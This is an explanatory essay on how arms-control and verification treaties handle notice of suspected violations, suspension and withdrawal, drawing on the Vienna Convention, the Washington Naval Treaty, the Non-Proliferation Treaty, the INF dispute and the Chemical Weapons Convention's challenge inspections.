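# Notice of Violation and Withdrawal in Arms-Control and Verification Agreements

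## What notice and withdrawal rules do, and the law that applies when a treaty is silent

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep or deploy. Many also have rules on how long the agreement lasts, what a party must do when it believes another has broken the terms, and how a party may leave. These rules tend to come near the end of the text, and they start to matter once relations between the parties have gone bad. Recent drafts of international agreements to limit AI contain similar clauses.

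Notice and withdrawal rules guard against silent defection and hasty exit. In silent defection, a party secretly breaks an agreement while claiming to abide by it. In hasty exit, a party leaves an agreement, or declares it over, before trying the procedures it offers. These rules are hard to draft because a rule against one failure can encourage the other.

Rules that make a treaty hard to leave can prevent hasty withdrawals, but they can also give a state a reason to cheat. Suppose that states A and B each promise to keep no more than 100 missiles, and that either may leave on a day's notice. A's satellites photograph a large new shed at one of B's bases. A's generals fear that it holds extra missiles, so A leaves the next morning, but the shed holds only tractors. To prevent another mistaken withdrawal, the two governments sign a new agreement that neither may leave without an independent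 finding of cheating and three years' notice. Some years later, a third state begins to threaten B. B now wants 130 missiles, but A will not raise the limit, and B cannot withdraw because it has no evidence of cheating. B therefore hides 30 extra missiles in the shed.

Helfer (2012) argues in *Terminating Treaties* that loose exit clauses invite self-serving departures, while strict ones may keep states from signing or push them into violations when compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected. On this account, a usable exit encourages a government to deal with changed circumstances openly instead of staying in and cheating. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement, and the record is mixed. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares two departures. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted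 missile defences, because the defences it planned would have violated the treaty. In 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, after violating its obligations. Both had a lawful exit available, but North Korea cheated anyway, so an exit clause is at best a partial remedy for undeclared violations.

### From suspicion to exit

An agreement with a full set of procedures takes a dispute through nine steps. The parties can settle it at any point before the end.

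1. Suspicion: a party sees something that does not fit what the other has declared, such as A's photograph of the shed.
2. Notice of violation: the party formally states that it believes the other has broken the agreement, and the statement starts a set procedure.
3. Clarification: the accused party answers, hands over data or opens the site.
4. Referral: if the answer does not satisfy the accuser, it takes the question to a committee of the parties or to a mediator.
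5. Finding: the people who examined the question report what they think happened. Where nobody has the power to make a binding finding, each government decides for itself.
6. Response: the injured party acts inside the agreement, for instance by holding back some of its own performance until the other complies.
7. Withdrawal notice: a party announces that it will leave.
8. Notice period: this is the time between the announcement and the date on which the leaving party's obligations end. Until that date it owes everything it owed before.
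9. Exit: the obligations end.

A party that wants to leave for reasons of its own can start with a withdrawal notice and accuse nobody.

### Violation, suspension, withdrawal and termination

Governments and newspapers often run these four together. In law they differ in who acts and in what becomes of the agreement.

| | Meaning | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | A party fails to do what the agreement requires | The agreement stays in force, and the violator still owes performance |
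| Suspension | One or more parties cease to perform some or all obligations while the agreement formally continues | The agreement stays in force, and performance can resume |
| Withdrawal (older texts also say denunciation) | One party lawfully departs by its own decision | A many-party agreement continues for the rest; a two-party agreement ends |
| Termination | The agreement ceases to exist for every party | Nobody owes further performance |

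A breach of a treaty, however serious, does not automatically end it, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 draft and commentary from which the modern rules come. The most common mistake is to assume that it does. A state also may not simply allege a breach and declare the treaty over. The Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, worried that governments would allege trivial or even fictitious breaches to escape treaties they had come to dislike.

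The effect of withdrawal depends on the number of parties. If state A leaves its missile agreement with state B, the agreement ends. If A leaves an agreement among forty states, the other thirty-nine are still bound to one another. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, this remains true even if withdrawals reduce the membership below the number required for the treaty to enter into force. However, the legal obligation doesn't guarantee that thirty-nine states will keep disarming while the fortieth builds missiles.

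### The default rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets general rules for treaties. Its rules on ending and leaving a treaty mostly fill gaps in what the parties wrote. The United Nations' status list for the Convention shows 118 parties, including China and Russia. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified it. Many of the rules still bind states outside the Convention as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

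Estimates of how many treaties lack an exit clause vary. Helfer reports a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen, mostly bilateral agreements. Sixty per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. An earlier survey found such clauses in nearly 90 per cent of treaties from 1967 to 1971, and Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, describes treaties without them as relatively few.

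The International Court of Justice applied most of the default rules to a single dispute in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). The dispute concerned dams, but the sequence of events will look familiar to arms controllers. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty, with no exit clause, to build a joint system of locks and power stations on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October.

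#### Leaving by the terms, by consent, or from a silent treaty

Under Article 54 of the Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty either as the treaty's own provisions allow or at any time if all the parties consent (FCDO, 1980).

Article 56 applies to treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party with that right must give at least twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission had observed that treaties which renew for fixed terms sometimes require six months' notice, while treaties of indefinite length more usually require twelve. It chose the longer period to protect the other parties.

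The drafting history of the phrase about the treaty's nature matters for arms control. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the rules for the Commission, proposed two lists. Parties could leave alliances and most trade treaties on notice, while peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The lists divided the drafters, as Helfer recounts, and the final article contains neither. But this history would weaken a government's case for leaving a disarmament treaty that is silent on withdrawal.

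Hungary lost on this point. The International Court of Justice saw no sign that the two states had meant to allow withdrawal from a long-term joint investment, so Hungary needed one of the Convention's limited grounds. North Korea also failed when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that states had deliberately left an exit clause out of the Covenant, since they had included one in a companion protocol and in other human rights treaties of the period. North Korea later submitted its overdue report as a party. State practice varies, though, and Helfer notes that the United States left a protocol on consular disputes that also had no exit clause, apparently with immediate effect.

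#### Leaving because of a breach

Under Article 60, a breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The International Law Commission preferred "material" to "fundamental" because a provision that looks ancillary may still have been a strong reason for joining. A duty to admit inspectors is a plausible example.

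In a two-party treaty, the injured side may invoke a material breach to terminate the treaty or to suspend it, in whole or in part. In a many-party treaty the remedies are narrower:

- The other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
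- Any party except the violator may suspend its own performance towards everyone, if the breach radically changes every party's position.

The Commission wrote the rule that lets a state suspend a treaty towards all other parties with disarmament treaties in mind. A state cannot rearm against only one neighbour, so building forbidden missiles to answer a violator would also break its promise to the law-abiding parties. Without the rule, it would have to choose between breaking the law and remaining exposed. The rule allows only suspension, and Article 60 never lets a single party terminate a multilateral treaty or withdraw from it because of a breach. A state that wants to leave the treaty needs an exit clause or another ground.

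A state that "invokes" a breach is making a claim that the other side may contest, and the claim can fail if it comes too early. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary's notice was premature because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the Danube five months later, not when it built the substitute works. Hungary had also damaged its own case by stopping work in 1989. Both states had broken the treaty, but their combined violations did not end it, and the judges found by eleven votes to four that it was still in force.

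Waiting too long also carries a risk. Under Article 45, a party that learns of a breach and carries on as if nothing had happened can lose the right to invoke it. The Commission wanted to stop governments from saving up a grievance and raising it years later to escape the treaty for some other reason. A party with evidence of silent defection therefore has a reason to give notice early, or at least to put its objection on record.

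#### Leaving because circumstances have changed

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for withdrawal, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A party cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

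Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's falling profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law. The International Court of Justice rejected all of these grounds and held that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases. A state trying to leave an arms-control agreement because it feared a new technology would probably struggle too, since the other parties could answer that everyone knew technology would advance.

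#### The procedure, and how long it takes

Under Article 65, a party that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", which the article does not define. If no party objects, it may go ahead; otherwise, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

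If twelve months pass after the objection without a solution, Article 66 allows any party to the dispute to request conciliation. Disputes over the most basic norms of international law can go to the International Court of Justice instead. Under the Convention's annex, available from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the parties have up to 120 days to choose five conciliators, who must issue a non-binding report within twelve months. If an objection comes at the end of the first three months and every later stage runs to its limit, the report arrives about 31 months after the original notice. China and Russia have entered reservations against Article 66, and the United States is outside the Convention, so the three states that matter most in many arms-control negotiations have not accepted this procedure.

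Hungary had given six days' notice. The International Court of Justice did not say how much notice would have been enough. It accepted that the procedural articles generally reflect customary law, and recalled that the parties should work out the length of notice in good faith, case by case.

Under Article 68, a party may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Some governments had objected that the other parties need to prepare and cannot do so if the notice might be revoked. The International Law Commission thought it more important to encourage parties to reconsider. South Africa announced in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. In February 2017 a South African court held the notice unconstitutional, as Helfer describes, and the government revoked it about eight months before it would have taken effect.

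Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a party from future performance but does not cancel rights and obligations that arose earlier. Helfer argues that this rule and the notice period together discourage a state from withdrawing and immediately doing what the treaty prohibited, or from using withdrawal to escape liability for past violations. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the regional human rights commission kept its jurisdiction over everything the state had done before the withdrawal took effect. A state that violated an arms-control treaty before withdrawing would likewise remain liable, but that liability would not itself eliminate the prohibited weapons.

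### Which defaults drafters replace

Article 56 is the default rule that drafters most often replace. An express exit clause, usually with six or twelve months' notice, prevents arguments about what the parties intended. In Helfer's view, it also makes governments more willing to ratify, because it insures them against a treaty that turns out badly.

Arms-control negotiators have also long written their own versions of Article 62 into treaties. The International Law Commission pointed to the naval limitation treaties of 1922 and 1936, which had provisions for changed circumstances. The modern form is the supreme-interests clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing party makes that judgment itself, and few governments would let a court or a rival rule on whether their survival is at stake.

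A state that withdraws under a treaty's exit clause also avoids most of Article 65. The three-month wait and the duty to settle objections apply to a party that relies on the Convention's own grounds. A party that uses the treaty's clause need only meet that clause's conditions, and an objection does not pause the notice period. Most treaties do not require a state to give reasons for leaving. Arms-control treaties often do, but Ahlström found that this duty restrained neither the United States nor North Korea.

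Article 60 expressly leaves room for a treaty's own rules on breach, and drafters will mostly need to add to the Convention's rules rather than replace them. The Convention sets no deadline for answering an accusation of cheating. It provides no inspectors and assigns nobody to examine the facts until a dispute reaches conciliation. In the shed example, A would have the right to claim a material breach but no way to find out about the tractors.

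## Choosing how long the agreement lasts and what ends it

A duration clause settles what happens when the parties do nothing. Some agreements carry on until a party acts to end them, and others lapse unless the parties act to keep them. Drafters have four basic options, which they often combine:

- The agreement stays in force until a party gives notice.
- It runs for a fixed term and expires unless the parties renew it.
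- It has unlimited duration, with a right to withdraw under stated conditions.
- It stays in force until a later settlement replaces it.

These options come under the most pressure in armistices, because the two armies hardly trust each other and a wrong guess about cheating can restart the war within hours.

### Armistices

The standard rules on armistices are in Articles 36 to 41 of the Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907). An armistice suspends the fighting but leaves the state of war in place. If the parties set no duration, Article 36 lets either side resume operations at any time, provided it warns the enemy within the agreed time. By default, an armistice therefore lasts until a party gives notice, and the parties choose the length of the warning. Articles 37 to 39 cover practical matters, such as whether the armistice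 applies to the whole war or one stretch of front, and how commanders notify their troops.

Under Articles 40 and 41, the permitted response depends on who committed the violation and how serious it is. If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. A serious violation by the other party gives the injured side the right to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume hostilities immediately.

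The regulations define neither "serious" nor "urgency", and in practice the injured side judges both. A nervous general can therefore call almost anything urgent. But without the urgency exception, an army under attack would have to wait through a warning period while the enemy advanced. The exception makes sense where a surprise attack can succeed overnight, but it is much harder to justify for a violation that takes years to give the violator an advantage, such as secretly building a battleship.

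The armistice of 11 November 1918 between Germany and the Allies set specific time limits in place of these defaults. Clause XXXIV, as printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Conditions of the Armistice with Germany* (1918), set a term of 36 days with an option to extend. If a party failed to carry out any clause during that term, the armistice could end on 48 hours' notice. The drafters made an exception for the return of civilians, which Germany had to complete within 15 days for some groups and a month for others. A delay in returning them, such as one caused by a late train, did not justify repudiating the armistice unless it came from "malice aforethought".

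The same clause provided for a permanent International Armistice Commission to help carry out the terms. The commission oversaw Germany's performance under the supreme authority of the Allied High Command, so it answered to Germany's enemies.

The 36-day term equals the longest delivery deadline in the document. Germany had 31 days to evacuate the Rhineland and hand over 5,000 locomotives, and 36 days to deliver 5,000 lorries. Whether or not the drafters planned it, the Allies would know by the expiry date how much Germany had delivered.

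The parties renewed the armistice on 13 December, 16 January and 16 February, according to the American treaty text held by the U.S. Census Bureau, and the Allies added terms each time. The first renewal, reproduced in *The Paris Peace Conference and the Treaty of Versailles*, ran to 17 January 1919 and let the Allied commander occupy a neutral zone east of the Rhine on six days' notice. It also promised a further extension until peace preliminaries were concluded, but only if the Allied governments approved. In February the parties dropped the fixed term. A telegram in Papers Past's *The Armistice* reported an indefinite extension with three days' notice of denunciation, and a new demand that Germany stop its offensive against the Poles.

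In June 1919 the Allies announced that the armistice would end unless Germany declared within five days that it would sign their peace treaty, according to a report in Papers Past's *Peace of Justice*. They then extended this to seven days, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1919) noted, which moved the deadline to 7 p.m. on 23 June. If Germany had not agreed by then, Allied armies would advance across the Rhine. Germany accepted on the last day and signed on 28 June.

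A short fixed term limits how long each party has to trust the other, but every renewal reopens the bargain, and the side that would suffer less from a lapse can demand more. The 1918 armistice let either party repudiate it, but its terms required Germany to give up 5,000 guns, 25,000 machine-guns and all its submarines. After that, the right to resume fighting was of very little use to Germany. The same thing could happen in arms control if one party disarms first. If B scraps half its missiles during a one-year agreement with A, A can demand further cuts before agreeing to a second year.

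If an agreement stays in force until a later settlement replaces it, the parties avoid those repeated deadlines and any gap between the two texts. But the settlement may never come. No peace treaty has yet replaced the Korean armistice of 1953. Drafters who choose this option should write the temporary rules as though they might last for decades.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. Their treaty capped capital ships, the largest warships, at 35,000 tons each. It also capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923.

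Article XXIII combined a minimum term with termination on notice. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) works as follows:

1. The treaty stays in force until at least 31 December 1936.
2. To end it on that date, a power must give notice two years beforehand. If nobody does, the treaty continues until two years after somebody gives notice.
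3. The notice goes in writing to the United States government, which passes it on to the others. The two years run from the date of receipt.
4. One power's notice terminates the treaty for all five.
5. All five must meet in conference within a year of the notice.

A power could withdraw without giving a reason or accusing anyone. The treaty also offered two options short of withdrawal. Under Article XXI, a power could call a conference to reconsider the terms if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it thought the war affected its naval defence.

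The minimum term gave navies and finance ministries about thirteen years to plan, and the continuation rule spared the parties a renewal negotiation if everyone was content. The fourth step was dangerous because four satisfied powers could not keep the treaty going among themselves without negotiating a new one.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. The formal letter, reprinted in the German legal survey *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cited Article XXIII without giving reasons. Ambassador Saito explained separately, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios between fleets. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused. Saito added that Japan did not intend to expand its navy.

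The American Secretary of State answered the same day. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Hull (1934) pointed out that the treaty still had two years to run, which the powers could use to negotiate. He expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew. Nobody disputed that Japan was acting lawfully, so the governments could spend their time on the fleets.

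#### What the powers did with the two years

The required conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, twenty days before the deadline, and ran until 26 March 1936, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, and Britain and the United States refused. The Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936, according to a U.S. Naval Institute essay. The remaining powers produced the London Naval Treaty of 1936.

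The talks that Article XXIII provided for could succeed only if the powers wanted an agreement. The U.S. Naval Institute essay blames Japan's admirals above all, but also notes that American and British leaders put little prestige behind the talks. They expected to win any naval race, and Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded Congress in 1934 to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years. The end of the treaty would also free the United States to fortify its Pacific islands, which Article XIX had forbidden at Japan's request. Because a notice ended the whole treaty, Japan could not drop the ratios and keep the ban on fortifications.

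The powers also designed ships, since Article III barred them from constructing or acquiring new capital ships outside the replacement rules but did not mention drawings. The enthusiast reference site Navypedia reports that Japan considered 24 battleship designs in 1934 and 1935, with displacements from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, all far over the treaty limit. By October 1935 Japan had settled the main features of what became the *Yamato*, including nine 460-millimetre guns, although the treaty allowed a maximum calibre of 406 millimetres.

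*World's Biggest Warship for Japan*, a dispatch in Papers Past, reports a London newspaper's claim in February 1936 that Japan would secretly start a 45,000-ton battleship at the end of the year. British officials still believed that Japan would keep to at least part of a new agreement and could not afford a gigantic programme. The treaty required each power to report the dimensions of replacement ships and the dates on which it laid their keels, but the design would be finished by the time those reports came due.

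Britain designed new battleships in 1936 within the treaty's restrictions, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Research guide B9*. Shipyards laid the keels of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The Auckland Star's *New Battleships* (1937) called this the earliest possible moment and listed both ships at 35,000 tons. The Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937) reported that Britain would start at least two more that year.

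The two-year notice period may not have delayed Japan at all, at least in building its largest ships. Navypedia dates the final *Yamato* design to March 1937, three months after the treaty ended. If that is right, Japan could not have started building much earlier anyway. The notice period did more for the other powers, which knew exactly when the limits would end and had time to prepare. A notice period delays the departing state only if the treaty also restricts the slow preparatory work, or if the period lasts longer than that work.

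### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's scheduled decision

The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty disagreed from the start about how long it should last, according to Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted unlimited duration with a supreme-interests clause, as in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Several states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons objected. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Switzerland did not want to bind itself forever while the nuclear powers made no progress on their own disarmament.

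Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of withdrawal. This would have avoided a collective fight over renewal, but it would also have let states leave at the end of each term without citing an extraordinary event.

In January 1968 the two superpowers offered a compromise, which became Article X. It kept the supreme-interests clause, with three months' notice of withdrawal. It also required a conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, which meant 71 of the 140 parties in 1989. A state's absence therefore counted in effect as a vote against every option.

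The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the decision was due in 1995. Graham, general counsel of the American arms-control agency, argued in 1989 that the conference could extend the treaty but not end it immediately. It also could not attach new conditions without using the much harder amendment procedure. A very short extension, such as a week, would be technically possible but contrary to the spirit of the article.

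Article X did not say what would happen if no option won a majority, though one more sentence would have settled the question. India, which was outside the treaty, and Nigeria, which was a party, both spoke of the treaty as expiring in 1995. Graham replied that it would continue until a majority agreed otherwise, and cited Egypt, which had accepted the compromise only on the understanding that the treaty could not end after 25 years. I think the drafting history shows that Graham's argument is stronger, but states that wanted concessions could still use the uncertainty as leverage.

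On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The parties did not amend the treaty, but as part of the bargain they adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included a goal of completing a comprehensive nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

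The scheduled decision brought in states that would not promise forever in 1968, and it let them judge the treaty on 25 years of experience. Majority voting meant that no single government could block the extension. But the decision gave states without nuclear weapons leverage only once. After 1995 they could still complain at review conferences or withdraw, but the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to extend the treaty.

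### Comparing the clauses

The label on a duration clause can be misleading. The other parties need to know how soon the obligations could end and how much warning they would get.

| Agreement | Stated duration | How it could end early or after its first term | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armistice, November 1918 | 36 days, renewable | Repudiation if a party failed to carry out a clause | 48 hours |
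| Armistice, from February 1919 | Indefinite | Denunciation | 3 days |
| Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific | 10 years, then until notice | Any party could terminate it after the first term | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To 31 December 1936, then until notice | Any party could terminate it for all | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, before the 1995 decision | 25 years, then a conference on extension | A party could withdraw, citing extraordinary events | 3 months |
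| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1995 | Indefinite | A party may withdraw, citing extraordinary events | 3 months |

The Four-Power Treaty, whose terms appear in *Directory and Chronicle* (1922), came out of the same Washington conference as the naval treaty. It mainly required its parties to consult one another, and twelve months' notice was enough to end it. The naval treaty restricted ships that take years to build, and it required two years' notice.

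The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has no end date, yet a party can leave in three months by claiming extraordinary events. The Washington treaty had an end date and required two years' notice. Unlimited duration is still valuable because the treaty continues even if nobody acts to renew it, and one party's departure does not end it for the rest, but it does not guarantee that any particular state will stay for long.

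The problem with a fixed term is that everybody knows the end date and can prepare for it. Graham warned that parties facing a possible expiry would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons the day after, and Britain laid new keels on 1 January 1937, the day after its naval treaty limits expired. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) raises the same worry about AI agreements, and adds that an expiry date gives lobbyists something to organise around. The parties may also fail to replace the agreement in time, as happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

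An agreement could instead end when it has achieved its purpose, but drafters rarely try this. Finke examined a group of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington and Non-Proliferation treaties, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was met. Such conditions are hard to write. The parties would have to agree in advance on what would count as success, and then agree years later that they had achieved it. A scheduled conference avoids the need to define success in advance by leaving the decision to people who will know more, though they will also have new things to bargain over.

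## Giving notice of a suspected violation

A party that suspects cheating has to decide when to object and what to put in writing. If its accusation is vague, the other side has nothing specific to answer, and a government that wants to leave the agreement can then treat the lack of an answer as proof of cheating.

A usable notice has five parts. In the shed example, A's notice to B might contain:

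1. The obligation: Article 2 limits each party to 100 missiles.
2. The conduct alleged: B is storing extra missiles in a new shed at its northern base.
3. The evidence that A can show: satellite photographs from 3 and 9 March, with coordinates.
4. The remedy: B opens the shed to inspectors and destroys any missiles above the limit.
5. The date: B answers by 20 March.

If the notice doesn't state a remedy, B cannot tell whether opening the shed would satisfy A. B can also go on promising an answer for years if the notice sets no deadline.

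Governments argue most about the evidence for a suspected violation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of building such a missile. According to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, wanted the Americans to name the missile, identify the test launches, and supply objective data showing that it had flown too far. The first two requests are reasonable in any dispute, but the third is harder to meet because data on a missile's flight can reveal how the accuser collected it.

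### Proving the charge without exposing the source

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes Russia's requests for information as attempts to learn how the United States had detected the missile. Russia in turn accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*. A request for evidence doesn't settle who is right, since an innocent government and a guilty one would both ask.

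An accuser can give the other side more evidence in private than it publishes, but outsiders cannot use the unpublished evidence to judge the charge. The United States eventually told Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designator for the launcher vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

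Inspection is a better solution because A doesn't need to explain how it learned about the shed if inspectors can go inside. A only has to use its secret intelligence to tell them where to look, and every party can then examine what they find. The United States did not have this option because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 (Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*).

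The accuser also has to choose between private and public notice. If A writes privately and the shed turns out to hold tractors, the matter ends with an apology. If B is guilty, it can remove the missiles without public humiliation. A public charge is harder to ignore and brings in allies, but it makes it harder for B to confess or for A to back down. Private notice also carries a political risk at home. The Obama administration knew of suspicious Russian tests for years before it accused Russia publicly, and two senators asked whether it had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START.

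A sensible default is to raise a suspected violation privately first and set a date after which the question goes to all the parties. This leaves time to discover an honest mistake without letting the accused government stall indefinitely.

### Where the evidence comes from

Arms-control agreements draw on four main sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
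| Declarations | What a party says it has, which gives others something to check | Anything the party leaves out |
| National technical means | Large buildings, movements and test flights | What is inside a building, or what it is for |
| Routine inspection | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Activity at undeclared sites |
| Challenge inspection | What is at a suspected site when inspectors arrive | Anything the party has already removed |

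National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. They worked well for detecting a radar that the Soviet Union was building in its interior in the 1980s. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. The United States detected the construction in 1983 and declared it a violation in January 1984. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, although it looked exactly like Soviet early-warning radars. It stopped construction in 1987, conceded the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process took seven years from detection to dismantling, even with a building-sized structure as evidence.

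Inspectors can find evidence that satellites can't, but their findings may still be incomplete. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites. The particles showed that nuclear material had been there, but not whether Iran had since used it up, mixed it with declared stocks or hidden it elsewhere.

Some forbidden properties are hard to see. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile at the centre of the INF dispute, but Andrea Thompson, an American official, answered that inspecting it would not confirm how far it could fly.

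A party could defeat all of these methods by keeping inspectors out and then pointing to the lack of proof. Treaties therefore often make access an obligation in its own right, so that refusing it is a violation whether or not the site contains anything prohibited. Because an innocent state may still have secrets to protect, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires access but lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons.

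### The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a suspicious state can pursue its concern as follows:

1. It asks the other state directly. That state must answer within 10 days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so.
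2. It can instead ask the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, to obtain the answer. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, the accused state has 10 days to reply, and the Council must pass on the reply within another 24 hours. The first exchange therefore takes at most 12 days.
3. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask the Council to seek more. The Council may call for a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. The article sets no deadline for this stage.
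4. If it is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend measures.
5. If its doubts remain 60 days after it went to the Council, it can request a special session of the conference of all the parties. It can do so earlier if it thinks the matter is urgent.

The Council tells all the parties about requests for clarification, so going through the Council also makes the accusation known to the whole membership.

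A state can skip these steps and request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The site can be anywhere under the other state's jurisdiction or control, declared or not. The requesting state submits the information behind its concern with its request, which goes to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks the request and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry, such as an airport.

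The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, with the accusing and accused states excluded. If the Council had to approve each inspection, the accused state's allies could block it by abstaining. Instead, the inspection goes ahead unless they can assemble a three-quarters majority against it in time.

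The accused state must give inspectors access within the site so they can establish the relevant facts, though it can propose alternatives to full access. It can refuse an observer from the accusing state, but the inspectors must record the refusal. Their final report covers what they found and how far the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state violated the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the inspection's cost.

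#### An inspection that nobody has requested

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory" two years after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people.

The issue came up again after the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Forty-five OPCW members wrote to Russia on 5 October 2021, and Russia replied with a 235-page document attacking the letter and some of Navalny's colleagues. RFE/RL noted that a challenge inspection was available but had "never been done before".

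Officials have rarely explained this lack of use. In the early 2000s the United States considered requesting inspections and had some sites in mind. When asked why it had not requested any, John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, called the OPCW "a very troubled organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. In 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met to work through the logistical, communications and political problems an inspection might raise, according to *Conduct Challenge Inspections Under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

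Another possible reason is that the rules give the accused at least 12 hours' warning, and probably more by the time inspectors reach the site, while the accuser stakes its reputation on what they find. If they find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared, and the Council will consider whether the request was abusive. Even a government that is fairly sure of its intelligence may therefore prefer to make its accusation at a press conference.

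### How the nuclear agency finds non-compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each state signs a safeguards agreement, declares its material and admits inspectors. If the inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's Director General reports it to its 35-member Board of Governors. If the board finds the state in non-compliance, it must report the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

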